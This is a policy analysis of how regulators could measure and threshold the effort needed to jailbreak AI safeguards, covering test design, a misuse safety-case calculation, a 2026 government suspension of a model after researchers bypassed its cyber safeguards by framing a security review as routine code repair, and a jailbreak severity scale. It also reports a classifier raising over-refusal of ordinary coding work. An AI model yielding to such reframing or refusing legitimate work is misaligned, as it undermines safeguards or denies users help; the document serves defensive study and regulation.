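Public tests can also become too easy, or may never have measured safeguards. Brown and colleagues report that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set on dangerous knowledge without refusing, so a high score on that set reflects what a model knows rather than how well it refuses. They also found that most existing safety tasks could be solved with an internet search or an unprotected open model, so an attacker would gain very little by breaking a stronger one.

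Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from deliberately training on them, but it makes a legal test harder to challenge. A company whose model failed couldn't check whether the questions were prohibited or the grader had made mistakes. The questions also don't stay secret for long if the model is hosted, because the developer's computers receive every question during the test. The regulator would have to forbid the developer from keeping the questions, or replace them for each test.

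A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules for writing questions and grading answers, along with a practice set, and use new questions for each official test. After a model fails, the regulator could show the developer the questions it failed and then retire them. FAR.AI does something similar by drawing attacks at random from its pool. Writing new questions for each test costs more, and it could cost a lot more if the biology questions, of which only 50 of 4,800 candidates survived, are typical.

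### Which way the errors point

A test overstates the difficulty of breaking a model when a real attacker could get help from the model that the test doesn't record. This happens when the attacks are static or purely automated, when the grader misses successful attacks, when the developer has trained the model on the test questions, or when the test ignores requests split into smaller parts. A test understates the difficulty when it counts successes that wouldn't help anyone, such as empty answers, answers that the jailbreak has made wrong, or information that an ordinary web search would find. It can also understate the difficulty by giving testers advantages that real attackers lack. In some of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, for example, the testers could see how confident a filter was in each decision.

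Over-refusal is a different problem because the measured difficulty of breaking the model may be accurate. The model is also hard to use because it refuses legitimate requests, and correcting the effort figure wouldn't fix that.

Other faults can raise or lower the result from one test to the next. Xu and colleagues had each of 13 attacks generate ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions. The most consistent attack had the same outcome all ten times on 11 of the questions. The least consistent had mixed results on all 12, even though it had the highest average success rate in the study's main comparison, at 67%. If such an attack works three times in ten on a particular question, a tester who tries it once will probably record a failure, while one who tries it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. A rule therefore has to specify the number of tries, and assessors should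 repeat the whole test to see how much the result varies.

The model can change between tests too. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3 after each of three successive stages of training. One attack's success rate within ten tries rose from 50% after the first stage to 67% after the second and 90% after the third. A developer that tested its model after the first stage and sold the finished version would have overstated how hard its safeguards were to defeat, so the test has to cover the version on sale.

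Jailbreak tests can make safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. These errors won't reliably cancel out, and developers have a reason to correct only the first kind. A company whose model fails can look through the recorded jailbreaks and show the regulator any that produced useless answers. If its model passes, it has little reason to look for jailbreaks that the test missed. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it attacking the models that passed.

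## Choosing the number: from attacker effort to expected harm

A legislator who set the minimum at 40 hours would have to justify choosing it over 20 or 200. That depends on how many attackers would give up before 40 hours and how much damage the rest would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to calculate this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer measures how long its safeguards take to evade, estimates how many people would attempt serious harm and how long they would persist, and compares the resulting risk with a limit.

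### From red-team hours to risk

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers one route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots how many answers each one has obtained against the time they have spent. An answer counts fully if it is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards.

The attackers in this safety case are novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if they spend more than two weeks on it. The calculation needs seven inputs:

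- *a*, the number of attempts expected in a year
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), how the time that attackers are willing to invest varies between them
- *p*_none(*t*), the chance of success after time *t* without the model
- *p*_pre(*t*), the same chance with a model that has no safeguards
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day to the model without safeguards
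- *E*(*r*), the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests

Only *E*(*r*) comes from the red team. Threat specialists estimate the other six, and tests of the model's capabilities help them estimate *p*_pre and *Q*.

The risk is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success. The model's uplift is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded model and the risk with no model at all:

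R(none) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

R(post) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*_post(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

uplift = R(post) − R(none)

The red team's result enters through *p*_post, the chance of success with the safeguarded model:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days, but the attacker's chance of success after *r* requests stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice makes three requests a day and has a 2% chance of success after 90 requests, which take 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 50 days, the novice reaches 2% on day 80. If half of all novices would work for 30 days but only a tenth would work for 80, the safeguards cut the number who reach a 2% chance by four-fifths.

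The published equation for R(none) uses *p*_pre where the definitions require *p*_none. This looks like a misprint, because safeguards can only delay success, so the uplift from the equation as printed could never be above zero.

A bigger problem is that Clymer and colleagues assume attackers keep sending the same requests to the model, however long evasion takes. Real attackers could give up and use a search engine instead. When safeguards are strong, the formula can therefore assign people who spend little time on an attempt a lower chance of success than they would have had without the model, and this imaginary benefit offsets real uplift for people who spend more. A developer could fix this by never letting *p*_post fall below *p*_none. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but say developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates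 the risk.

### The argument around the estimate

A risk estimate made before release can't cover jailbreaks discovered later, so the hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. After release, it keeps a red team working, with permission to search social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If the forecast risk rises above the limit, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

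The safety case then rests on these claims:

- The model can raise this type of risk above the limit only by helping novices along the one route the developer has studied.
- The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of a warning.
- The tests and the uplift model overstate the risk, if anything, for at least a month ahead.
- The estimate for the coming month is below the limit.
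- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Writing the claims out like this helps a regulator see which ones to question. For example, the developer supports the claim about overstated risk by hiring red-teamers with a record of evading safeguards, paying them well for success and giving them no shares in the company. But expert judgement is the only evidence listed that the harmful requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are cautious enough.

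Clymer and colleagues test the one-month deadline by simulation. Novices start attempts at random times, then a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the faster pace possible without safeguards. In the paper's example, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month was fast enough. The inputs are illustrative, though, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

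### The UK institute's principles

The safety case follows five steps that the UK institute had published in February 2025. Under the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer:

1. states what its safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind
2. lists its safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that maintain the others over time
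3. gathers evidence that they work, and has third parties produce or assess some of it
4. plans regular reassessments
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally shares its reasoning with outsiders

These steps would make a good template for what a developer must file with a regulator, but they don't include a pass mark. A developer whose safeguards take six hours to evade and one whose safeguards take 600 could both complete all five. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced the safety case, the AI Security Institute asks what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the time needed to evade safeguards and give a way to derive a threshold from it. They leave users of the method to decide how much harm is acceptable.

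### Three invented groups of attackers

A simpler version of the calculation, in which all the figures are invented, shows how one could derive a minimum from a limit on harm. It assumes that each successful attack causes $1 billion of damage and that three groups of people try every year. Within each group, the share still trying after *h* hours is e^(−*h*/*m*), where *m* is the group's average patience in hours. People who give up do no more harm than they would have done without the model.

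| | Casual | Committed | Expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trying each year | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 1,102 |
| Average patience | 2 hours | 20 hours | 200 hours | |
| Added chance of success once past the safeguards | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.5% | |
| Added harm per year with no safeguards | $100m | $100m | $50m | $250m |
| If safeguards take 1 hour to defeat | $60.7m | $95.1m | $49.8m | $206m |
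| If they take 10 hours | $0.7m | $60.7m | $47.6m | $109m |
| If they take 100 hours | $0.0m | $0.7m | $30.3m | $31m |

Raising the minimum from one hour to ten prevents $97 million of harm a year, mostly by deterring casual attackers. Raising it from ten to 100 prevents another $78 million, but adds 90 hours of difficulty instead of nine. At 100 hours, almost all the remaining harm comes from two experts.

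If the law capped added harm at $100 million a year, the minimum would be about 13 hours of attacker effort. If it capped harm at $20 million, the minimum would be about 183 hours, so a limit five times as strict requires 14 times the effort. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but a legislature is better placed to debate how much harm is acceptable than whether 13 hours is enough.

The table also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of time. If 100 hours is an average and jailbreaks turn up at random, some people who would have given up before 100 hours succeed, and the harm is $52 million instead of $31 million. If novices need 100 hours but experts need ten, the harm is $48 million. A legal minimum written as a single average would not reflect either effect.

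### How long a jailbreak lasts

Sharing jailbreaks changes the calculation much more. Suppose safeguards take 50 hours to defeat, which on the same invented figures allows $47 million of harm a year. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, nobody needs to spend time defeating the safeguards, and harm accumulates at the unprotected rate of $250 million a year until the developer repairs them.

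| Time until repair | Added harm that year |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $48m |
| 30 days | $64m |
| 117 days | $112m |
| 1 year | $250m |

The jailbreak takes 50 hours to find in every row, but the developer exceeds the $100 million limit only if repairs are slow. The 117-day figure comes from *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025), which found that this was the median time between the disclosure of a flaw in one of Apache's open-source libraries and the first release without it. The developer of a hosted model should be able to act much faster, because it controls every copy.

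Spreading the harm evenly over the year is a simplification. A one-day gap may be nearly useless to someone who needs months of help, but it could be enough for someone who can get a complete plan in one session. Anthropic assumes in its February 2026 risk report that novices would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, but says it can't be confident about this.

Repair time also matters when the finder keeps the jailbreak secret. Someone with 60 questions might be able to use only three answers a day, the rate in Clymer and colleagues' example. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find and lasts a year, they need only those 50 hours. If the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day of its first use, they get only three answers from each one, so they need 20 jailbreaks, which take 1,000 hours to find.

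However, a repair that blocks only the exact jailbreak might leave a variant that takes two hours to find, making the total just 88 hours. Experience with software suggests this is a real danger. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents against each other over flaws in code. The attacking agent still won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code. The rounds weren't independent, and code differs from a model's safeguards, but a regulator should still have testers attack the repaired version before counting a jailbreak as fixed.

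Anthropic had planned to detect secret jailbreaks by checking conversations after they ended, using slower, more thorough classifiers to look for what the live ones had missed. By February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". It relied instead on its live classifiers, its bounty, outside red-teamers, and contractors who search the dark web.

The bounty may also keep jailbreaks off the black market. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy any jailbreak a novice could afford. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the budget Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice. A seller could earn more by selling to several buyers, but each extra buyer is another person who might report the jailbreak for the reward.

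Account bans add to the effort even when the jailbreak keeps working. Banning red-teamers repeatedly would waste their time and make the results erratic, so Clymer and colleagues measure bans separately. The main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells its members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. As a hypothetical example, if opening each new account took five hours and an attacker lost 20 accounts, bans would add 100 hours to a 50-hour jailbreak.

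Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A regulator would also need to know how quickly the people behind such accounts came back to account for bans in the uplift model.

Anthropic's record on repairs is mixed. It had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the invented example with 50-hour safeguards, that would mean $67 million to $88 million of harm a year. According to the February report, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025, which is better than it predicted. But Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to repair the jailbreaks that its bounty and outside testers found, and one repair was still unfinished. A law could set a maximum repair time alongside the minimum effort. The deadline could perhaps be shorter for more serious jailbreaks,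 if a severity score like the one Anthropic has proposed proves reliable.

### Guesses about attackers

The weakest inputs are the number of attackers and their patience. In the invented example, raising the number of experts from two a year to ten increases the minimum for a $100 million limit from 13 hours to 183. Nobody can count would-be mass murderers accurately enough to tell whether there are two or ten, and a developer that wanted a low minimum could choose the smaller number.

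Clymer and colleagues agree that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none and that developers can make cautious choices. They also acknowledge that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Caution doesn't remove the uncertainty, and a regulator still has to decide how much of the resulting burden developers should bear.

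Anthropic's February report covers much of the same ground but has no comparable calculation. Anthropic considers how many questions an attacker would need, how often jailbreaks are available and how fast it fixes them, and concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible". It says the risk is hard to assess partly because attackers' characteristics and skills are uncertain.

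Anthropic has some data on how much a model helps novices. In one trial, people spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unprotected Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. But every plan contained critical failures, so the scores can't be used as the chance of success in the uplift model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want experiments with human users to become a core part of safety testing, because what matters is how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools. More trials would improve the estimates of *p*_none and *p*_pre, but not the estimate of how many people would try.

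For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar calculation, but estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes per year. The estimates come from experts, and the calculation includes the spread between them, so the result is a range of possible risks instead of a single figure. A regulator could require, say, that 90% of that range fall below the limit. Developers would then benefit from better evidence, because a narrower range would make the limit easier to meet.

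### The attackers and users the case leaves out

Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers only novices, but in the invented example, experts account for 98% of the harm that remains at 100 hours. That share depends on the example's inputs, but skilled people do try to misuse models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some involving biology. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, several attempts came from researchers whose work could have aided weapons development. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Such attackers may therefore need far less time to get past safeguards than a novice who asks plainly dangerous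 questions.

In February, Anthropic assessed expert-backed teams separately and argued that the risk from them was low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help them much with new kinds of weapon. It had not extended its strongest filters to every use such teams might make of the model, partly because doing so could hold back beneficial research. The argument that the risk is low gets weaker as models improve, and a minimum based on how long novices keep trying wouldn't show that expert-backed teams pose little risk. Anthropic also says it may in future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current red-teaming can simulate. Until testers can imitate those attackers, a regulator would have no measurement of how many hours they need to defeat the safeguards to use in its calculation.

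The claim that safeguards stay in place has already failed once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about.

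Anthropic's February report, published while this was still going on, listed exemptions for up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company, for government users with security clearances, and for a few hundred others. The classifiers weren't running, so the contractors didn't have to spend any time defeating them, let alone 1,700 hours. A regulator that accepted a safety case would therefore have to check that the tested safeguards were switched on for every group of users, and keep checking after release.

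## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon got around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic took the model offline for nearly three weeks. The government seemed to want more than a minimum-effort rule would require, since such a rule allows for somebody eventually getting past the safeguards. According to CNAS, the United States had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. This is the only known case of a government forcing a model off the market over a jailbreak.

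### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and repairing software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main thing that kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking capabilities.

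Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to point out software flaws by presenting the work as routine code repair, after it had refused an open request for a security review. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. According to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the White House learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every leading model worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

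Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks were about the jailbreak and nobody called it a national security threat until the afternoon.

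The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The government did not publish the order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China, but never one that covered every foreigner in the world. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer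 at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the legal powers behind it weren't designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

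### How serious was the bypass?

The administration's case came mainly from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He also noted that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

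On the day of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already public. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

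Anthropic later repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models, and several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, using the bypass this way would have given an attacker almost no help that other models couldn't provide.

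These tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the targets were easy. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and says the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. A weak model and a very strong one may both find such flaws. To learn whether the technique unlocked abilities that only Mythos had, someone would have to try it on flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post describes no test of this kind.

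Moussouris sided with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable work AI can do for defenders, and that Amazon's researchers asked only for that. She denies that this was a bypass. But Fable 5 had refused the same work when the researchers asked for it openly, so it was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though possibly a harmless one. Anthropic had shown her the researchers' paper privately, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

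Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said Amazon's findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. That supports Anthropic, but most of the signatories can't have judged the evidence. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and says her colleagues signed without seeing it. Sacks isn't independent either, since he advises the administration whose decision he was defending.

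Officials had other reasons to worry about the model. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Senator Mark Warner later said the agency's chief had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during a test. The newsletter Resilient Cyber relates his account but cautions that several people found the story exaggerated. Such a result would show how dangerous the model could be without safeguards, but not how hard the safeguards were to defeat, which was the subject of Amazon's report.

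The administration and Anthropic also quarrelled over access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The news site Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

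### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5's classifiers blocked many requests that looked only slightly suspicious and were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because an attacker who gets just past the classifiers still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says Amazon's technique reached only a borderline case that the classifiers block out of caution.

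Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, in consultation with the government, to recognise this behaviour. It says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The claim about vagueness matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though account monitoring might catch them first. The 99% also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. A high block rate against any static attack is weak evidence that the new classifier would block a version reworked to get past it.

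Anthropic admits that the classifier has increased over-refusal by flagging harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been right about the harm to defenders, but whether she was wrong about the fix depends on how well the classifier catches reworded requests.

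According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary doesn't include CAISI's methods, hours of testing or success rates. If the original safeguards were that strong, their general quality can't have been the reason for the department's order.

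Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It opened a programme for outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The new classifier alone couldn't guarantee that later bypasses would be found and repaired, and these measures would help the company do both.

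### The demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass

It was never entirely clear what Anthropic had to do to get its model back. Sacks said it had to fix the reported jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that can't be bypassed. Willison quotes an Axios passage in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said an "attitude fix" might be enough if that didn't happen.

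Anthropic could meet Sacks's demand in a couple of weeks, but it probably could never meet the demand for unbreakable guardrails, and no laboratory can test a company's attitude. The settlement looks closest to Sacks's version, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the one technique. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it said people would find more jailbreaks.

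A zero-bypass standard would have taken every model off the market if it had applied to everyone. Anthropic said that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Outside tests suggest that Anthropic wasn't just arguing in its own interest. Resilient Cyber describes an experiment in which Nicola Franco, a researcher at the institute AI4I, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. The best attack succeeded on 6.1% of the requests (roughly 480) for Fable 5 and 11.5% for Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the suspension.

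One official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. This position is coherent, since a small flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. But if no safeguards can be perfect, requiring perfect ones amounts to banning public access to any model above a certain capability. The government could impose such a ban openly, without needing to test the safeguards.

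A zero-bypass standard would also give companies bad incentives. A developer would gain nothing by raising the effort needed for a jailbreak from six hours to 1,700, because the model would fail either way. The developer might instead remove abilities that defenders use, as security experts warned Axios. Companies that found a jailbreak in a partner's model might not report it if they thought doing so could take the product off the market.

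### Vassilev's proof

A Commerce Department scientist had already argued that no developer could meet a zero-bypass standard. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2026), of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that any finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. NIST publicised the proof on 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched and three days before the department sent its order.

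The argument adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Some mathematicians had hoped to derive all of mathematics from a small set of basic statements, or axioms. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of these statements as a new axiom still leaves other true statements that can't be proved.

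Vassilev starts from Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem, which says that for any mechanical procedure for verifying claims, there is a truth it can't verify. In Vassilev's adaptation, the guardrails correspond to the procedure and the harmful prompt they fail to catch corresponds to the unverifiable truth. If the developer adds a rule against that prompt, the guardrails are still a finite set, so the argument applies again.

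Vassilev's argument also applies to defence-in-depth. Vassilev counts training-data cleaning, safety training, classifiers and programs that run alongside the model as guardrails, and a combination of finite layers is still finite.

The proof has limits, though. It can only apply to models that still do something useful, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak. Real models also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a developer could in principle list all the harmful ones. In practice, the list would be far too long to write.

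More importantly for a legal minimum, the proof shows that a successful prompt exists but not how long it takes to find. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find and one that takes ten years would both satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between a prompt that unlocks one harmless debugging task and one that unlocks a whole class of cyberattacks. NIST notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method and doesn't rule out making systems much harder to exploit.

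Even without the proof, officials had plenty of evidence that perfect safeguards were unrealistic. By December 2025, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had attacked. The proof is another reason to expect that the next generation of safeguards won't be perfect either.

Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates against newly found prompts, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He aims for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". A minimum-effort rule rests on a very similar idea, although he doesn't propose a figure for a legal minimum.

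His aim still leaves open whose resources count. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case had less than $30,000, so they could not afford a jailbreak that cost $40,000 to find, but an intelligence agency easily could. Because jailbreaks can be shared, developers would have to outspend the richest attacker who is willing to share one, or repair the model before many people can use the jailbreak.

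### Would a difficulty threshold have changed the outcome?

Amazon's finding would probably not have counted against Fable 5 under the hypothetical 40-hour rule, because the rule concerns universal jailbreaks and Anthropic says nobody had found one for this model. A regulator might have ordered a retest, but would have had no grounds for an immediate withdrawal.

However, under the rule, Fable 5 might not have been on sale in the first place. Bounty testers spent about 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That result is consistent with up to a 21% chance that a pair of attackers would find one in 40 hours each, and the rule's limit is 10%. Anthropic says that red-teamers, including the US government and AISI, spent thousands of hours on the safeguards. That could have been enough if at least 29 separate pairs had each worked the full 40 hours without success, but Anthropic hasn't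 said how the work was divided. The rule would most likely have delayed the launch until there was better evidence.

If the rule counted any jailbreak, Fable 5 would almost certainly have failed before release, because AISI's testers found one that worked for single questions within a few hours. Jassy was discussing Amazon's bypass with officials two days after the launch. Most competing models would have failed too, so the rule would have had nearly the same effect as a zero-bypass standard.

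The dispute also shows a weakness in measuring only effort. Anthropic agreed that the bypass was relatively simple but argued that it was harmless. Under a rule that counted only hours, the bypass would have been a serious failure because it was easy. To avoid this, a regulator would have to exclude help that weaker models already give from the prohibited outcome, or use a separate measure of severity. Anthropic and its partners began drafting such a measure after the suspension.

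No threshold would have settled the dispute over Mythos and China. If officials acted mainly because they no longer trusted Anthropic to control access, a better score on Fable 5's safeguards might not have changed their minds. A statute could still have required them to state their reasons and allow time for a test, unless it let them skip the process in an emergency.

Much of the evidence remains unpublished, which makes firmer conclusions difficult. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have released Amazon's report, the full directive, or the evidence for the suspected Chinese access. It is unclear whether the other companies that called officials had found their own jailbreaks or were repeating Amazon's concern; Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak. CAISI's results, if published, would show whether the new classifier stops variants of the technique.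 The most useful missing figure for a minimum-effort rule is the time Amazon's researchers spent, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the bypass took one person an afternoon or several specialists two full days.

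## Rating single jailbreaks by severity

The hypothetical 40-hour rule applies to a whole model, but the dispute over Fable 5 was about one jailbreak. The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious it was. An alternative to a legal minimum is to leave the model on sale, score each jailbreak found by severity, and use the score to set how quickly the developer has to act. The developer might only have to record a trivial jailbreak, but have to restrict access the same day for the most serious kind.

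Software companies already score security flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in July 2026, soon after Fable 5 returned, and the Frontier Model Forum published its own in November. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor first scores the jailbreak on four axes:

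- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is 4, for output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on. If it works on only one software flaw, it scores 0.
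- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is broad, easy to use and public. In all other cases, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the developer has no quick fix, or because a single output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself.

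Assessors can also raise the level if the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with others that the developer hasn't fixed. Severity scores for software flaws often miss this danger. SC Media's *Stop patching by score* describes two flaws in PaperCut's server software, one that bypasses the login and one that loads unsafe code. Neither is much use to an attacker alone, but together they let an outsider run programs on the server. Two jailbreaks could combine similarly if one got a model to find flaws and the other got it to write the code to exploit them.

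Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high score for capability gain. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is 0 because every scanner detects it, and the jailbreak's rating drops to CJS-0.

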